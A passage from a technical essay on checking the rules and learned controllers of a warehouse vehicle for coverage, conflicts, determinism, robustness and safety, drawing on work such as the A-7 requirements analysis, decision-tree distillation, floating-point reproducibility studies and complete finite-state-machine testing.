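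Some overlaps are harmless because both rules lead to the same result. *Analyzing Tabular and State-Transition Requirements Specifications in PVS* (Owre, Rushby and Shankar, 1995) describes how the theorem prover PVS turns coverage and disjointness into statements for the user to prove about each table. PVS skips the disjointness check for two rules with identical results. It also skips the coverage check if the last row of the table is an ELSE row, since that row catches everything the other rows miss. Leaving it out is logically sound, but the coverage check can then no longer find a situation that the writer forgot.

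### Errors that two review teams missed

Heitmeyer and colleagues ran their checker on the requirements document for the flight software of the US Navy's A-7 aircraft. A team of computer scientists and a team of the engineers who maintained the software had already reviewed it carefully.

The checker first went through 36 tables that set an output according to current conditions. It reported 19 errors, of which 17 were real, all of them coverage errors. Nine arose because the tables ignored a third possible value of a variable called Slewing. Three more dated from a revision that raised the number of steering phases from three to four without updating every table. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that the reviewers had missed gaps in particular because a reader can spot a conflict from the table alone, but must know every value a variable can take to spot a gap. The document gave that information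 elsewhere or left it out. The warehouse engineers could make the same mistake by adding "dimly lit" to their list of lighting values and forgetting to update the rules.

The two false alarms involved values that described the combined settings of two devices. *Consistency Checks for SCR-Style Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer and Labaw, 1993), the first report of the experiment, explains that the tool checked only true/false variables, so it lacked the information to establish that these rows were complete.

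The checker then tested the disjointness of three much larger tables, which have 700 rows in total and specify when the software switches between modes of operation. It found 57 conflicts. In one, the software could switch to either of two navigation modes if the Doppler radar came on at a latitude between 70 and 80 degrees while certain other conditions held. Many of the conflicts came from the prose documents behind the tables. A few were probably false alarms, because they involved events that could not happen. The whole analysis took 245 seconds on a workstation of the time.

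Heimdahl and Leveson obtained a similar result with TCAS II, a system that helps commercial aircraft avoid collisions. They wrote its requirements as state machines, with a table of conditions for each move between states. Their tool checked for inputs with no specified response (incompleteness) and inputs that could lead to two different states (inconsistency). According to Heitmeyer and colleagues, the tool found errors that an extensive manual review had missed.

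### Requirements tables today

Engineers can now buy these checks as part of Simulink, a widely used program for modelling control systems. According to MathWorks' *Analyze Requirements Table Blocks for Requirements Specification Problems*, the analysis treats inputs as independent by default, so it can report problems for combinations of inputs that never occur. To avoid these false alarms, engineers can include the rest of the model in the analysis or state assumptions about what is physically impossible, though a wrong assumption can hide a real error.

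The checks become much harder when rules refer to the past. Menghi, Balai and colleagues, in *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements*, give a small example for a car:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| throttle above 0 | speed = previous speed + throttle |
| previous speed = 160 | speed below 160 |
| throttle below 0 | speed below previous speed |

If the driver presses the throttle at 160 km/h, the first row requires a speed above 160 and the second requires a speed below 160. If the throttle is at zero and the previous speed was not 160, no row applies. Simulink could not analyse even this short table, because the rows use previous values and some allow a range of results. The warehouse rules would have the same problem if the vehicle had to slow down for a person it detected three seconds ago.

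Menghi and colleagues show that no program can decide, for every table of this kind, whether it is complete and consistent. Their tool, THEANO, translates a table into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. They tested it on 160 tables, for up to two hours each. When it searched only sequences up to a fixed length, it determined whether each table was complete, usually within seconds, and found the conflicts in all the inconsistent tables within three minutes. It did not confirm that any consistent table was free of conflicts. The solver can prove a conflict with one example, but it has to eliminate every possible sequence to rule conflicts out. Engineers may also not know how long the sequences must be, and the tool can miss errors if they set the maximum length too low.

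Before these checks can run, someone has to translate the written rules into logical conditions. "Door" in the warehouse rules could mean that the vehicle is near a door or that it is passing through one. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a tool for finding such ambiguities. It produces five independent translations of a requirement into logic, and a solver looks for values on which they disagree, such as a temperature exactly at a limit. A language model then uses these values to rewrite the requirement more precisely. If all five translations share a misreading, the solver will find no disagreement.

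### Four rules for the warehouse

Suppose the engineers write four rules for the vehicle:

1. If a person is present, stop.
2. If there is an obstacle and no person, steer around.
3. If there is a door and no person, slow.
4. If none of the four factors is present, proceed.

Let D, O, P and V stand for door, obstacle, person and other vehicle, and let ¬ mean "not". The coverage formula is

P ∨ (O ∧ ¬P) ∨ (D ∧ ¬P) ∨ (¬D ∧ ¬O ∧ ¬P ∧ ¬V),

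which simplifies to P ∨ O ∨ D ∨ ¬V. This is false only when another vehicle is present and nothing else is, which is situation s2. The vehicle has no action there.

Four rules form six pairs. Rule 1 requires a person and the other three require that no person is present, so rule 1 cannot overlap with any of them. Rule 4 excludes doors and obstacles, so it cannot overlap with rule 2 or rule 3. Rules 2 and 3 overlap when O ∧ D ∧ ¬P is true, which happens in s13 and s14, where an obstacle blocks a doorway and nobody is there. The rules then assign the vehicle two actions, steer around and slow.

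The engineers have to decide how to repair these faults, because the formulas don't determine which action to choose. Either "proceed" or "slow" would close the gap at s2, and they choose "slow" because the other vehicle may turn into the aisle. For the blocked doorway, they could keep either of the two conflicting actions. They keep "stop", because the doorway may be too narrow to steer around the obstacle, and a vehicle that only slows will still reach it.

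| Situation | Factors present | Original rules | Repaired rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | none | proceed | proceed |
| s2 | other vehicle | **no action** | slow |
| s5, s6 | obstacle, with or without other vehicle | steer around | steer around |
| s9, s10 | door, with or without other vehicle | slow | slow |
| s13, s14 | door and obstacle, with or without other vehicle | **steer around and slow** | stop |
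| the other eight | person, with any combination of the rest | stop | stop |

The repaired conditions are:

- stop: P ∨ (D ∧ O)
- steer around: O ∧ ¬D ∧ ¬P
- slow: ¬O ∧ ¬P ∧ (D ∨ V)
- proceed: ¬D ∧ ¬O ∧ ¬P ∧ ¬V

On rechecking, all eight situations with a person lead only to "stop". Without a person but with an obstacle, the vehicle stops if there is a door and steers around the obstacle if there isn't. With neither a person nor an obstacle, it slows if there is a door or another vehicle, and otherwise proceeds. Ten situations now lead to "stop", two to "steer around", three to "slow" and one to "proceed", which accounts for all sixteen. This check does not cover whether the actions are safe, which a later section discusses.

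A programmer could have hidden all three faults without noticing. If rule 4 had been "otherwise, proceed", the vehicle would have driven on at normal speed in s2, and the coverage check would have passed. If the software had tried the rules in order and used the first that applied, it would have steered around obstacles in doorways, and nobody would have seen a conflict. The shortened grid from the previous section, which left out s13 to s16, would also have hidden the conflict.

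### Learned rules that can have visible gaps

When training produces the rule, what the checks can find depends on the form in which the controller stores it.

The simplest learned controller is a lookup table. For each of the sixteen situations, the table holds estimates of the reward that will follow each of four actions, and the vehicle takes the action with the highest estimate. If a situation never came up in training, its estimates still have their starting values, often all zero. The software will choose an action anyway, perhaps the first one in the table. The engineers can find these rows by counting how often training updated each one. They should also look for ties, where the choice between two actions depends on the order in which they are listed.

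A decision tree is a series of yes/no tests that ends in an action. Each test has exactly two outcomes, so every input follows one path to one action, and the tree passes both checks by construction. The tree can still neglect a situation. For example, if no test concerns other vehicles, s2 gets the same action as the empty aisle. An engineer can discover this by reading the tree, if it is short enough.

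A *case-based policy* stores examples of states together with the actions taken in them, and handles a new state by finding the most similar example. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that can have gaps. If sᵢ is a stored state and d measures distance, a new state s is "known" when

minᵢ d(s, sᵢ) ≤ θ,

where θ is a threshold that the designer chooses. In a known state the controller takes the action from the nearest example. In any other state it has no action of its own, and an existing controller that is safer but performs less well takes over.

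Suppose θ is 0.5 and the warehouse vehicle has a stored example with an obstacle 4.0 metres away, a speed of 1.0 metres per second and the action "slow". If the obstacle is 4.3 metres away and the speed is 1.4, the distance between the two states is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the vehicle slows. If the obstacle is 4.4 metres away and the speed is still 1.4, the distance is about 0.57, and the vehicle has no action unless another example is closer. Coverage here depends on experience, which makes it much more informative than the coverage of a tree, but it also depends on θ. If the designer raises θ to 1, both states become known without any new examples, and with a large enough θ there are no gaps.

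Having many examples does not guarantee good behaviour either. García and Fernández describe an informal experiment in which they stored 600,000 examples from a controller that kept a simulated helicopter hovering. A policy that copied the action from the nearest example kept crashing the helicopter. They think small differences between the copied actions and the right ones added up until the helicopter reached states far from any example, where the copied actions were badly wrong. Their threshold version used the original controller in such states and stored its actions as new examples.

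### Why a network always passes

A typical network for the warehouse vehicle calculates a score for each of the four actions, and the software takes the action with the highest score. Written as a rule table, the network has the conditions "proceed has the highest score", "slow has the highest score", and so on. If the software breaks ties in a fixed order, exactly one of these conditions is true for every input, so both formulas are true. This is the case even before training, when the weights are random. Action coverage therefore holds trivially, as it does for a table whose only row is ELSE.

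Where the network's training has a gap, the network extrapolates without support, as with the forklift in the first section. If training included no blocked doorways, the vehicle might steer towards the door frame when it reaches one, because steering around pallets worked in open aisles. The engineers have to look for such gaps in the training records, and a later section covers that search.

The engineers can still usefully check disjointness, but they have to check it for situations instead of single inputs. If the vehicle stops for some readings of "person ahead, no door" and slows for others, the situation has two actions, and the uniformity hypothesis is false for it. To look for such cases, the engineers can run the network on many recorded readings from each of the sixteen situations and count how often it outputs each action. Even if all the recorded readings from a situation produce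 the same action, an unrecorded reading could produce a different one.

A solver can sometimes determine whether a network chooses the same action for every input in a region. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the general form of the check. A network f fails if any input x in a set X produces an output f(x) in a set Y of unwanted outputs. To check that a situation has one action, the engineers let X be the readings that belong to "person ahead, no door" and let Y be all the outputs in which some action other than "stop" has the highest score. If the solver proves that no such x exists, the network chooses "stop" for every reading in X. If one does exist, an exact solver can return it as a counterexample.

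This check is limited in practice by computing time and by the need to define X in numbers. In the worst case, the time for an exact search grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods calculate bounds on the network's output, but if the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the solver has to split the region into smaller and smaller pieces. Defining X is feasible for a vehicle with a few distance sensors, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values amount to "a person ahead". Marzari and colleagues note that X is typically a small neighbourhood around one state, to allow for sensor noise. Proving that the vehicle stops throughout that neighbourhood leaves most of the situation unchecked.

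### Extracting rules from a network

Engineers can also try to extract a readable rule table from the network. They record the network's observations and actions as it runs, fit a decision tree to reproduce the actions, and test the tree on held-out records. The usual measure is *fidelity*, which *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines as the percentage of states in which the extracted policy and the original choose the same action.

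Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled decision trees from networks that control simulated drones cooperating to capture targets on a 20 by 20 grid. They recorded 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 runs. Trees built on the drones' raw observations agreed with the networks 78.2% of the time. Agreement rose to 97.9% when the trees used 50 features designed to describe the situation in more meaningful terms, such as the distance to the nearest target. Each tree had about 1,800 tests.

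They turned the trees into a probabilistic model and used a model checker to calculate the chance of a collision during a run of up to 200 steps. It came to 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. But this figure describes a model of the trees, whereas the networks fly the drones. The tree and the network disagree in 2.1% of decisions. In the worst case every disagreement leads to a collision, so the most that the calculation guarantees for the networks is

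0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2.

Farooq and Iqbal point out that this guarantees nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the worst case below the 1% limit, the tree and the network could disagree in no more than 0.007 / 200 = 0.000035 of decisions, or about one in 29,000. Farooq and Iqbal held back 20,000 records for measuring fidelity. Even finding no disagreements in those records would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about one in 6,700.

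They therefore ran the networks themselves in 10,000 simulated episodes, and collisions occurred in 0.2% of them. Only 7% of the disagreements between tree and network were in states where a drone was close to another, which helps explain why the tree and the networks had such similar collision rates. The evidence that the networks rarely collide comes from those episodes, which didn't need the tree. The tree is more useful for showing which conditions lead to collisions. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read the small branches, of 8 to 15 tests, that end in collision-prone states. The measured rates apply only to drones that start at random positions, as they did in training. They warn that clustered starts could give different results.

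A tree with high overall fidelity can also misrepresent the network in the situations that matter here. If blocked doorways make up 0.5% of the warehouse records, a tree that disagrees with the network on all of them can still have a fidelity of 99.5%. The tree might stop at a blocked doorway while the network steers into the frame. An engineer who checked the tree would then approve a binding that the vehicle doesn't have. Measuring fidelity separately for each of the sixteen situations would reveal the disagreement, as long as the records contain enough examples of each. Where the inputs are simple enough, a solver could prove that the network takes the tree's action throughout a region.

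Another option is to discard the network and let the tree drive the vehicle. The engineers would then be checking the actual controller, so the tree would no longer have to agree with the network, but they would have to test its performance again. The tree would not necessarily perform worse than the network. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* reports a decision tree that outperformed a policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

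The tree still has to be small enough for people to check. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, find that extracted trees often remain too large for people to understand reliably. They simplify a tree one edit at a time, run it again after each edit, and keep the edit only if a statistical test indicates that performance has not dropped unacceptably. An edit can pass this test and still change the action in a rare situation, because performance is measured over whole tasks. The engineers therefore need to recheck the sixteen situations on the tree they install.

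## Making the same situation always produce the same action

Under the repaired rules, the vehicle must stop when a person is present. Seeing it stop once does not show that it always will. The software might be nondeterministic and respond differently to identical sensor readings. It might also be deterministic but stop for one reading of a person and only slow for another, since no two readings of the same scene are quite alike. Engineers have to check for both problems, because making the software deterministic does not fix the second.

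### Learning, sampling, ties and memory

The most obvious source of variation is learning that continues in service. Engineers can prevent it by switching learning off and storing the network's weights where the vehicle cannot change them. To check that the weights have not changed, they can compute a hash, a short value that changes if any bit changes, and compare it at every start-up with the hash of the approved version. Retraining after release, which a later section covers, creates a new version that needs approval.

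Sampling is also fairly easy to remove by having the controller always take the most probable action. This changes the policy, so test results for the sampled version do not carry over. Some developers instead fix the seed of the random number generator, so it produces the same series of numbers in every run. But the action then depends on how many numbers the program has already used, so the vehicle might stop for a pallet at its fortieth decision and steer around the same pallet at its forty-first.

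Repeating an input a few times is a weak test of whether a controller still samples its actions at random. An action with a probability of 1% has a 90% chance of not appearing in ten repeats, and you need 299 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it. Searching the code for calls to the random number generator is quicker.

If two actions have exactly the same score, the software needs a fixed order of preference. The engineers can test this by feeding equal scores to the step that selects the action. Near-ties cause more trouble, because tiny changes in the calculation can change which action scores higher. The engineers should log the gap between the two highest scores and look at the readings where it is smallest.

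A controller's internal memory can change its action for a given reading, so the engineers should record the memory with the readings and clear it at known points, such as the start of each journey. They can test its effect by presenting the same reading after different histories. If the action changes, the list of situations needs separate entries for that reading, as it did for "empty aisle".

### Rounding and parallel arithmetic

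Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A large network adds up millions of products, and parallel processors split the sums into parts. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists several things that change the order, including the number of inputs the processor handles together (the *batch*), the choice between implementations of the same operation, and settings such as the block size within an operation.

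Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four language models with sampling switched off, so that a model always took the most probable next token (a word or part of one). They ran the models on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of graphics processor (GPU), the number of GPUs and the batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. In the 32-bit format FP32, that accuracy didn't vary, although small differences remained on other problem sets.

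These differences came from near-ties. In one example, two answers to the same question agreed until one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The answers diverged from there. A vehicle could have the same problem, because one different action changes what its sensors report next, and two journeys that began identically may soon have little in common. Yuan and colleagues warn that the "deterministic" settings in popular machine-learning software do not always remove the variation. Their remedy stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but does all the calculations in 32 bits.

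An exact replay can miss this kind of variation. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six text-to-image models. Repeating a run exactly always produced the same image, bit for bit. But generating the image in a batch instead of alone, with the same prompt and seed, changed nearly every image. The exception was one model, which batching did not affect in two of its three number formats. The paper also compared another model on two types of GPU, and no image was identical on both.

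Suppose a central server runs the neural network for a fleet of warehouse vehicles and processes their readings in batches. Whether one vehicle stops could then depend on how many others sent readings at the same time. An engineer who replayed that vehicle's log alone would get the same action every time, but perhaps not the action the vehicle took. Engineers therefore need to repeat the test with different batch sizes and on every type of processor in use. *DiFR* (2025) reports that He and Thinking Machines Lab eliminated much of this variation with routines that give the same result whatever the batch. These routines guarantee the same result only while the model, software and device stay the same.

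Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran an image classifier on four Raspberry Pi boards, which have small processors of a kind that a vehicle might carry. The classifier's FP32 outputs were identical on all four boards as long as they used the same back end, the software that carries out the network's calculations. When the researchers changed only the back end on one board, the outputs changed for all 1,000 test images, but the labels stayed the same.

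They then converted the network to INT8, which represents its numbers as 8-bit integers. The outputs became identical on every board and back end, because adding integers gives the same total in any order. Two larger networks also gave identical INT8 outputs on two different processors.

The conversion made the small network about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast and the larger ones up to five times as fast. But it also changed the label for 2.7% of images with the small network, and for 6.8% and 8.0% with the larger ones. With the small network, the labels that changed were mostly ones where its confidence was low. An INT8 version is in effect a different controller, so the engineers should check the bindings on the version they install.

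Integer arithmetic doesn't guarantee repeatability on every processor. Some x86 processors, the kind in most desktop computers, use an instruction that caps intermediate sums at 32,767. The sum 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 is 36,900, so the instruction reduces it to 32,767, and the final total then depends on which products the software pairs. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also found that one software package accepted their request for a particular back end and then used another without warning. A test report should therefore record which back end ran.

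### Timing

Even if every calculation is repeatable, timing can change its inputs. The vehicle's camera and laser scanner work at their own rates. If the processor is busy, the controller may combine a new laser reading with an old image, or choose its action a tenth of a second late, when a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second has travelled another 20 centimetres. Engineers can address this by running the controller on a fixed schedule, putting a time on every reading, processing readings in a fixed order, and handing over to the fallback if the controller misses a deadline. To test these measures, they can replay the same recorded sensor data through the whole system several times, with the processor idle and then heavily loaded, and compare the actions and their timing.

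### When readings of the same situation differ

Once the engineers have dealt with all of this, the same reading and memory always give the same action. But a person standing at a fixed distance can still produce different readings. Suppose the network has learned to stop when the measured distance to a person is below 6 metres and to slow otherwise, and the sensor can be off by up to 0.2 metres either way. If someone stands 5.9 metres ahead, the readings range from 5.7 to 6.1 metres, so the vehicle switches between stopping and slowing even though its software is deterministic.

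The property that the vehicle lacks here is *robustness*. Let R be a region of readings, such as all those that the sensor can produce for a person 5.9 metres ahead. The controller is robust on R if there is one action a such that

π(x) = a for every reading x in R.

A controller is deterministic if it always produces the same action for the same reading, and robust in a region R if it produces the same action for every reading in R. If R contains every reading that belongs to a situation, robustness in R means that the situation has a single action, so the uniformity hypothesis holds for the choice of action. In the example, the controller is robust for a person closer than 5.8 metres, where it always stops, and for a person at 6.2 metres or more, where it always slows. Between these distances, its action depends on the noise.

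For a network that scores each action, robustness means that the score of a is the highest throughout R. Engineers can also require it to exceed every other score by a minimum gap. If rounding can change each score by at most ε, a gap of more than 2ε ensures that the same action scores highest on every set-up. This helps with the solvers in the previous section. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that people can verify a floating-point network's behaviour only if they know the order of all its operations. If ε bounds the rounding error for every order, a proof with the wider gap removes the need to know which order is used.

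If the engineers have no solver, they can place a dummy at a fixed spot, record several hundred readings and count how often each action results. If 300 independent readings all lead to "stop", the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of readings in those conditions lead to anything else. Readings taken a few milliseconds apart are not independent, so the engineers should spread the recording over different days and lighting conditions.

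No useful controller is robust everywhere. If the vehicle stops for a person at 3 metres and slows for one at 10, its action has to change at some distance in between, and near that distance noise can make it switch. The engineers can try to put the change where either action is safe, which the next section discusses. They can also add memory, so that the vehicle stops when the measured distance falls below 6.0 metres and moves again only when it rises above 6.5. Readings for a person standing still differ by at most 0.4 metres, so noise alone can no longer make a stopped vehicle start again. The action for a reading of 6.2 metres now depends on whether the vehicle has already stopped, so the engineers have to record whether it has stopped as well as the reading.

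### Replay and diagnosis

Deterministic software is useful to an assessor even when it is not robust. If the vehicle hits a rack, engineers can load the recorded readings, memory, weights and set-up, and reproduce its actions. They can then change one thing at a time, such as by removing a reflection from the camera image, and see whether the action changes. With a controller that samples its actions, a different action might be due to chance, and they would need many runs to find out.

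Replay works less well for testing a repair. If the repaired controller brakes earlier, the vehicle would have been in a different position a second later, and the recorded readings no longer match what its sensors would have reported. From that point on, the engineers need a simulator.

### Proving correctness with a finite number of tests

For some controllers, determinism also lets testers prove that a program is correct. Gleirscher and Peleska (2021) do this in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* for the supervisor of a robot arm that shares a work cell and a spot welder with a human operator. The supervisor is a program that detects dangerous events, such as the operator coming near the active welder, and makes the robot respond. A program is correct if it responds to every sequence of inputs as a reference model does. They call a test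 suite *complete* when, under stated assumptions, a program passes every test if and only if it is correct.

The reference model is a *finite state machine*. It has a limited number of internal states, and each transition maps a state and an input to an output and a next state. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2021) calls a machine completely specified if every pair of state and input has at least one transition, and deterministic if every pair has at most one. These properties extend the coverage and determinism of the rule tables to include internal state.

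The repaired warehouse rules show why a finite number of tests can be enough. They have no memory, so the reference machine has one state and 16 inputs, one for each situation. If the program has no memory either, 16 tests of one input each are enough. But suppose a leftover variable gives the program a second internal state, so that it stops for the first person it meets and drives on when it meets the next. Testers who restart the program before each input will never see this. If they test all 16 × 16 = 256 sequences of two inputs, the first input can put the program in its second state and the second can test a situation there. In general, if the program has at most m states, it can get to any reachable state within m − 1 inputs, so testing all 16ᵐ sequences of m inputs is sufficient. For three states, that is 4,096 sequences.

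When the reference machine has several states, the tests need further inputs to reveal which state the program has moved to. Huang and Peleska give an example with three states and two inputs, a and b. If the program also has at most three states, five tests of three inputs each are complete. Their example of a faulty program passes four of these tests and fails only the one that applies a three times, where it outputs 1, 0, 1 instead of 1, 0, 0.

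Their larger example is a controller with 24 states and nine inputs that operates the "fasten seat belt" and "return to seat" signs in an aircraft cabin. The complete suite has 518 tests if the program has no more states than the reference, 4,069 if it may have one more, and 35,325 if it may have two more. To prove only that the signs respond correctly to a loss of cabin pressure, testers need 193 tests instead of 518.

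The proof assumes that the program is deterministic, because otherwise a program that passes a sequence once might fail it the next time. It also assumes that the program has no more states than the testers allowed for, because otherwise a fault could lie beyond the end of their longest sequence. Each test uses one concrete input to represent a whole class, so the proof also relies on the uniformity hypothesis.

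In *Sound Development of Safety Supervisors*, Gleirscher, Plecher and Peleska (2022) check these assumptions by inspecting the code. A tool generates the supervisor in a simple form, so standard text-search programs can confirm that it has the same states and conditions as the reference. No two conditions can be true at once, and within each state the code responds the same way to every input that meets the same condition. Gleirscher and Peleska also guard against errors in the test software by planting faults in the supervisor and checking that the tests find them.

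The engineers cannot do the same for a neural network. It has no readable conditions that divide its inputs into classes, and if its memory consists of a hundred 32-bit numbers, it could have up to 2³²⁰⁰ internal states. Complete testing is better suited to a small decision tree, or to a supervisor or fallback that limits what the network can do. Complete testing also assumes that the reference is correct, so it cannot reveal a dangerous action in the reference itself.

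### When a random policy performs better

Huang and Peleska consider only deterministic machines because, they write, "determinism is always required in the context of safety-critical control systems". Ladkin doubted that practice is so strict. Another objection is theoretical: requiring determinism can make a controller perform worse.

In problems with finitely many states and actions, if a controller can observe the full state of its surroundings, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, show that this guarantee can fail when sensors cannot tell two states apart. Their example has two states, two actions and a single observation.

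Suppose a warehouse vehicle shuttles between the north and south ends of an aisle, which look identical to its sensors. It has to turn left at the north end and right at the south end. A correct turn earns 1 point and takes it to the other end, while a wrong turn loses 1 point and leaves it where it is. A *memoryless* policy uses only the current reading, so if it is deterministic, it must always turn left or always turn right. If the vehicle always turns left, it earns at most one point before getting stuck at the south end, where it loses a point at every step. If it picks each turn with equal probability, it averages zero points per step.

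The table compares point totals in which each step's points count 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, a common way of weighting future rewards.

| Policy | Points at successive steps | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| Correct turn every time, with sensors that distinguish the ends | 1, 1, 1, … | 10 |
| Alternate left and right, starting with a wrong turn | −1, 1, 1, … | 8 |
| Choose at random, 50:50 | 0 on average | 0 |
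| Always left, starting at the north end | 1, −1, −1, … | −8 |

The random policy scores 8 points more than the best deterministic memoryless policy, and larger rewards and penalties would make this difference arbitrarily large. But the random policy still scores 10 points less than the vehicle could with better sensors.

A random policy can also do better than a deterministic one when the rules limit an average. Suppose the vehicle can take a short route through an aisle where people walk, delivering 10 pallets an hour and spending 20 minutes of each hour near people. On a longer route it delivers 6 pallets an hour and meets nobody. The rules allow an average of 10 minutes an hour near people. A policy that always takes the same route has to use the long one. If the vehicle instead chooses between the routes with equal probability each hour, it delivers 8 pallets an hour on average and just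 meets the limit.

In both examples, a little memory removes the need for randomness. A controller that alternates between left and right makes at most one wrong turn. Alternating between the routes also delivers 8 pallets an hour, and it keeps to the limit over every two hours, whereas the random policy has a 1 in 32 chance of choosing the short route five hours in a row. Someone approving the vehicle should prefer the alternating policy.

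Memory is harder to add in realistic problems. Singh and colleagues object that methods for estimating the hidden state rely on strong assumptions, such as knowing the number of states in advance, and need a lot of computation and data. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call these methods "notoriously expensive". These complaints date from the 1990s, and networks with memory are now common. Memory still makes the assessor's work harder, however, because every extra internal state can multiply the number of tests. Finding the best policy without memory is also difficult. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Littman's proof that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

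Better sensing is often simpler. If the engineers paint a different marker at each end of the aisle, the two ends become separate situations, each with its own action, and the vehicle can score the full 10 points. If they can't change the sensors or the building, they can accept lower performance, such as by making the vehicle wait for an operator at each end or always take the long route.

Developers can also keep the random policy and record every random number it uses. Replay then works because the recorded numbers become part of the input, but the same situation can still lead to different actions, so the assessor would have to check that every action the policy might choose in a situation is safe there.

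## Showing that the bound actions are safe

The engineers now know which action the vehicle takes in each of the sixteen situations. They still have to show that each action π(s) belongs to Safe(s), the set of acceptable actions in situation s. The easiest way would be to approve or reject each row of the table, but whether this works depends on what they mean by "safe".

### Judging one action at a time

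Under some definitions of safety, a state-action pair can't be classified as safe or unsafe by itself. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines a policy as safe if operators can recall the machine at a random moment and it returns to its starting point with at least a chosen probability. In one example, two policies take the same action in the starting state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end up in a state it can never leave. Moldovan and Abbeel explain that safety depends on how often a policy visits a state, as well as on which states it visits.

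Suppose one warehouse aisle has a loose floor grating that traps a wheel on 1% of crossings, and the vehicle must have at least a 90% chance of finishing its shift without getting stuck. With the binding "grating ahead: proceed", a route that crosses the grating ten times meets this requirement, because 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904, but a route with eleven crossings and the same binding fails, at about 0.895.

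Recent work on *faults* in learned policies assesses individual state-action pairs. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) defines a state as safe if some policy avoids every failure from that state onward, whatever the outcomes of its actions. A fault is a state-action pair that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

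For example, a vehicle that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s. Suppose it is moving at 2 m/s, 1.5 metres from a pallet, and chooses an action every half second. If it proceeds, it will be 0.5 metres from the pallet at its next decision and will hit the pallet whatever it chooses then. Choosing "proceed" at 1.5 metres is therefore a fault. If the vehicle then chooses "stop" at 0.5 metres, that choice is not a fault, even though the crash follows it, because the vehicle was already in an unsafe state.

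For a finite list of states, a program can find the safe ones by giving each failure state the value 1 and every other state the value 0, then repeatedly updating the other states with

V(s) = minₐ maxₛ′ V(s′),

where s′ ranges over the states that action a can lead to. The maximum assumes the worst outcome of each action, and the minimum picks the best action. When the values stop changing, the states with value 0 are safe.

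The two approaches agree once the definitions are clear. Schmalz and Jain ignore probabilities, so if a trapped wheel counts as a failure, even the first crossing of the grating is a fault. A policy that starts in a safe state and never commits a fault stays in safe states, so it never fails. Checking pairs one by one is therefore valid for worst-case safety, as long as each check covers everything that could follow. If the requirement allows a small risk, as Moldovan and Abbeel's does, the risk builds up over the journey and the engineers have to judge the whole policy. They could use both approaches, allowing no faults that lead to hitting a person and limiting the probability of a trapped wheel.

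The sixteen situations are too coarse for either approach, because none of them specifies speed or distance. "Stop" may be the right action when a person is present, but the vehicle may still hit the person if it came round a blind corner too fast. The fault would then be in the row for an empty aisle, where the action is "proceed". The engineers can split the rows by speed and distance, or limit the vehicle's speed so that it can always stop within the distance it can see.

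The calculation takes much longer when the states are more detailed. Schmalz and Jain describe a method that works backwards from the failure states in time proportional to the size of the problem, but they call it unusable in practice because there are too many unsafe states. An earlier algorithm, TarjanSafe, often explores only a small part of the problem, but in the worst case it has to follow every path separately. Schmalz and Jain construct problems in which 42 states give more than a million paths. Their own algorithm avoids this by starting from a given policy and changing it only where it finds unsafe states. All three methods need a finite list of states and of the possible results of each action.

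### Proving what a network does over a region

Most networks take continuous inputs, which nobody can list one by one, but the solvers described earlier can still prove that a network chooses one action throughout a region. As a small example, let x be the distance to a person in metres, and let h = max(0, 6 − x). The network scores "stop" at 2h and "slow" at h + 0.5. The engineers want to prove that "stop" scores higher for every x from 2 to 5.

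One method is to calculate bounds on the scores. Over this region h lies between 1 and 4, so the score for "stop" lies between 2 and 8 and the score for "slow" between 1.5 and 4.5. These ranges overlap, so they don't yet prove which score is higher. If the solver splits the region at 3.5, 4.25 and 4.625 metres and recalculates, the ranges don't overlap in any of the four pieces, which completes the proof.

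An exact method considers the two cases of h = max(0, 6 − x): h is 6 − x when x is below 6, and 0 otherwise. Only the first case occurs in this region, so the score for "stop" exceeds the score for "slow" by 5.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. A network with 300 such units, called ReLUs, can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver of the same name that splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

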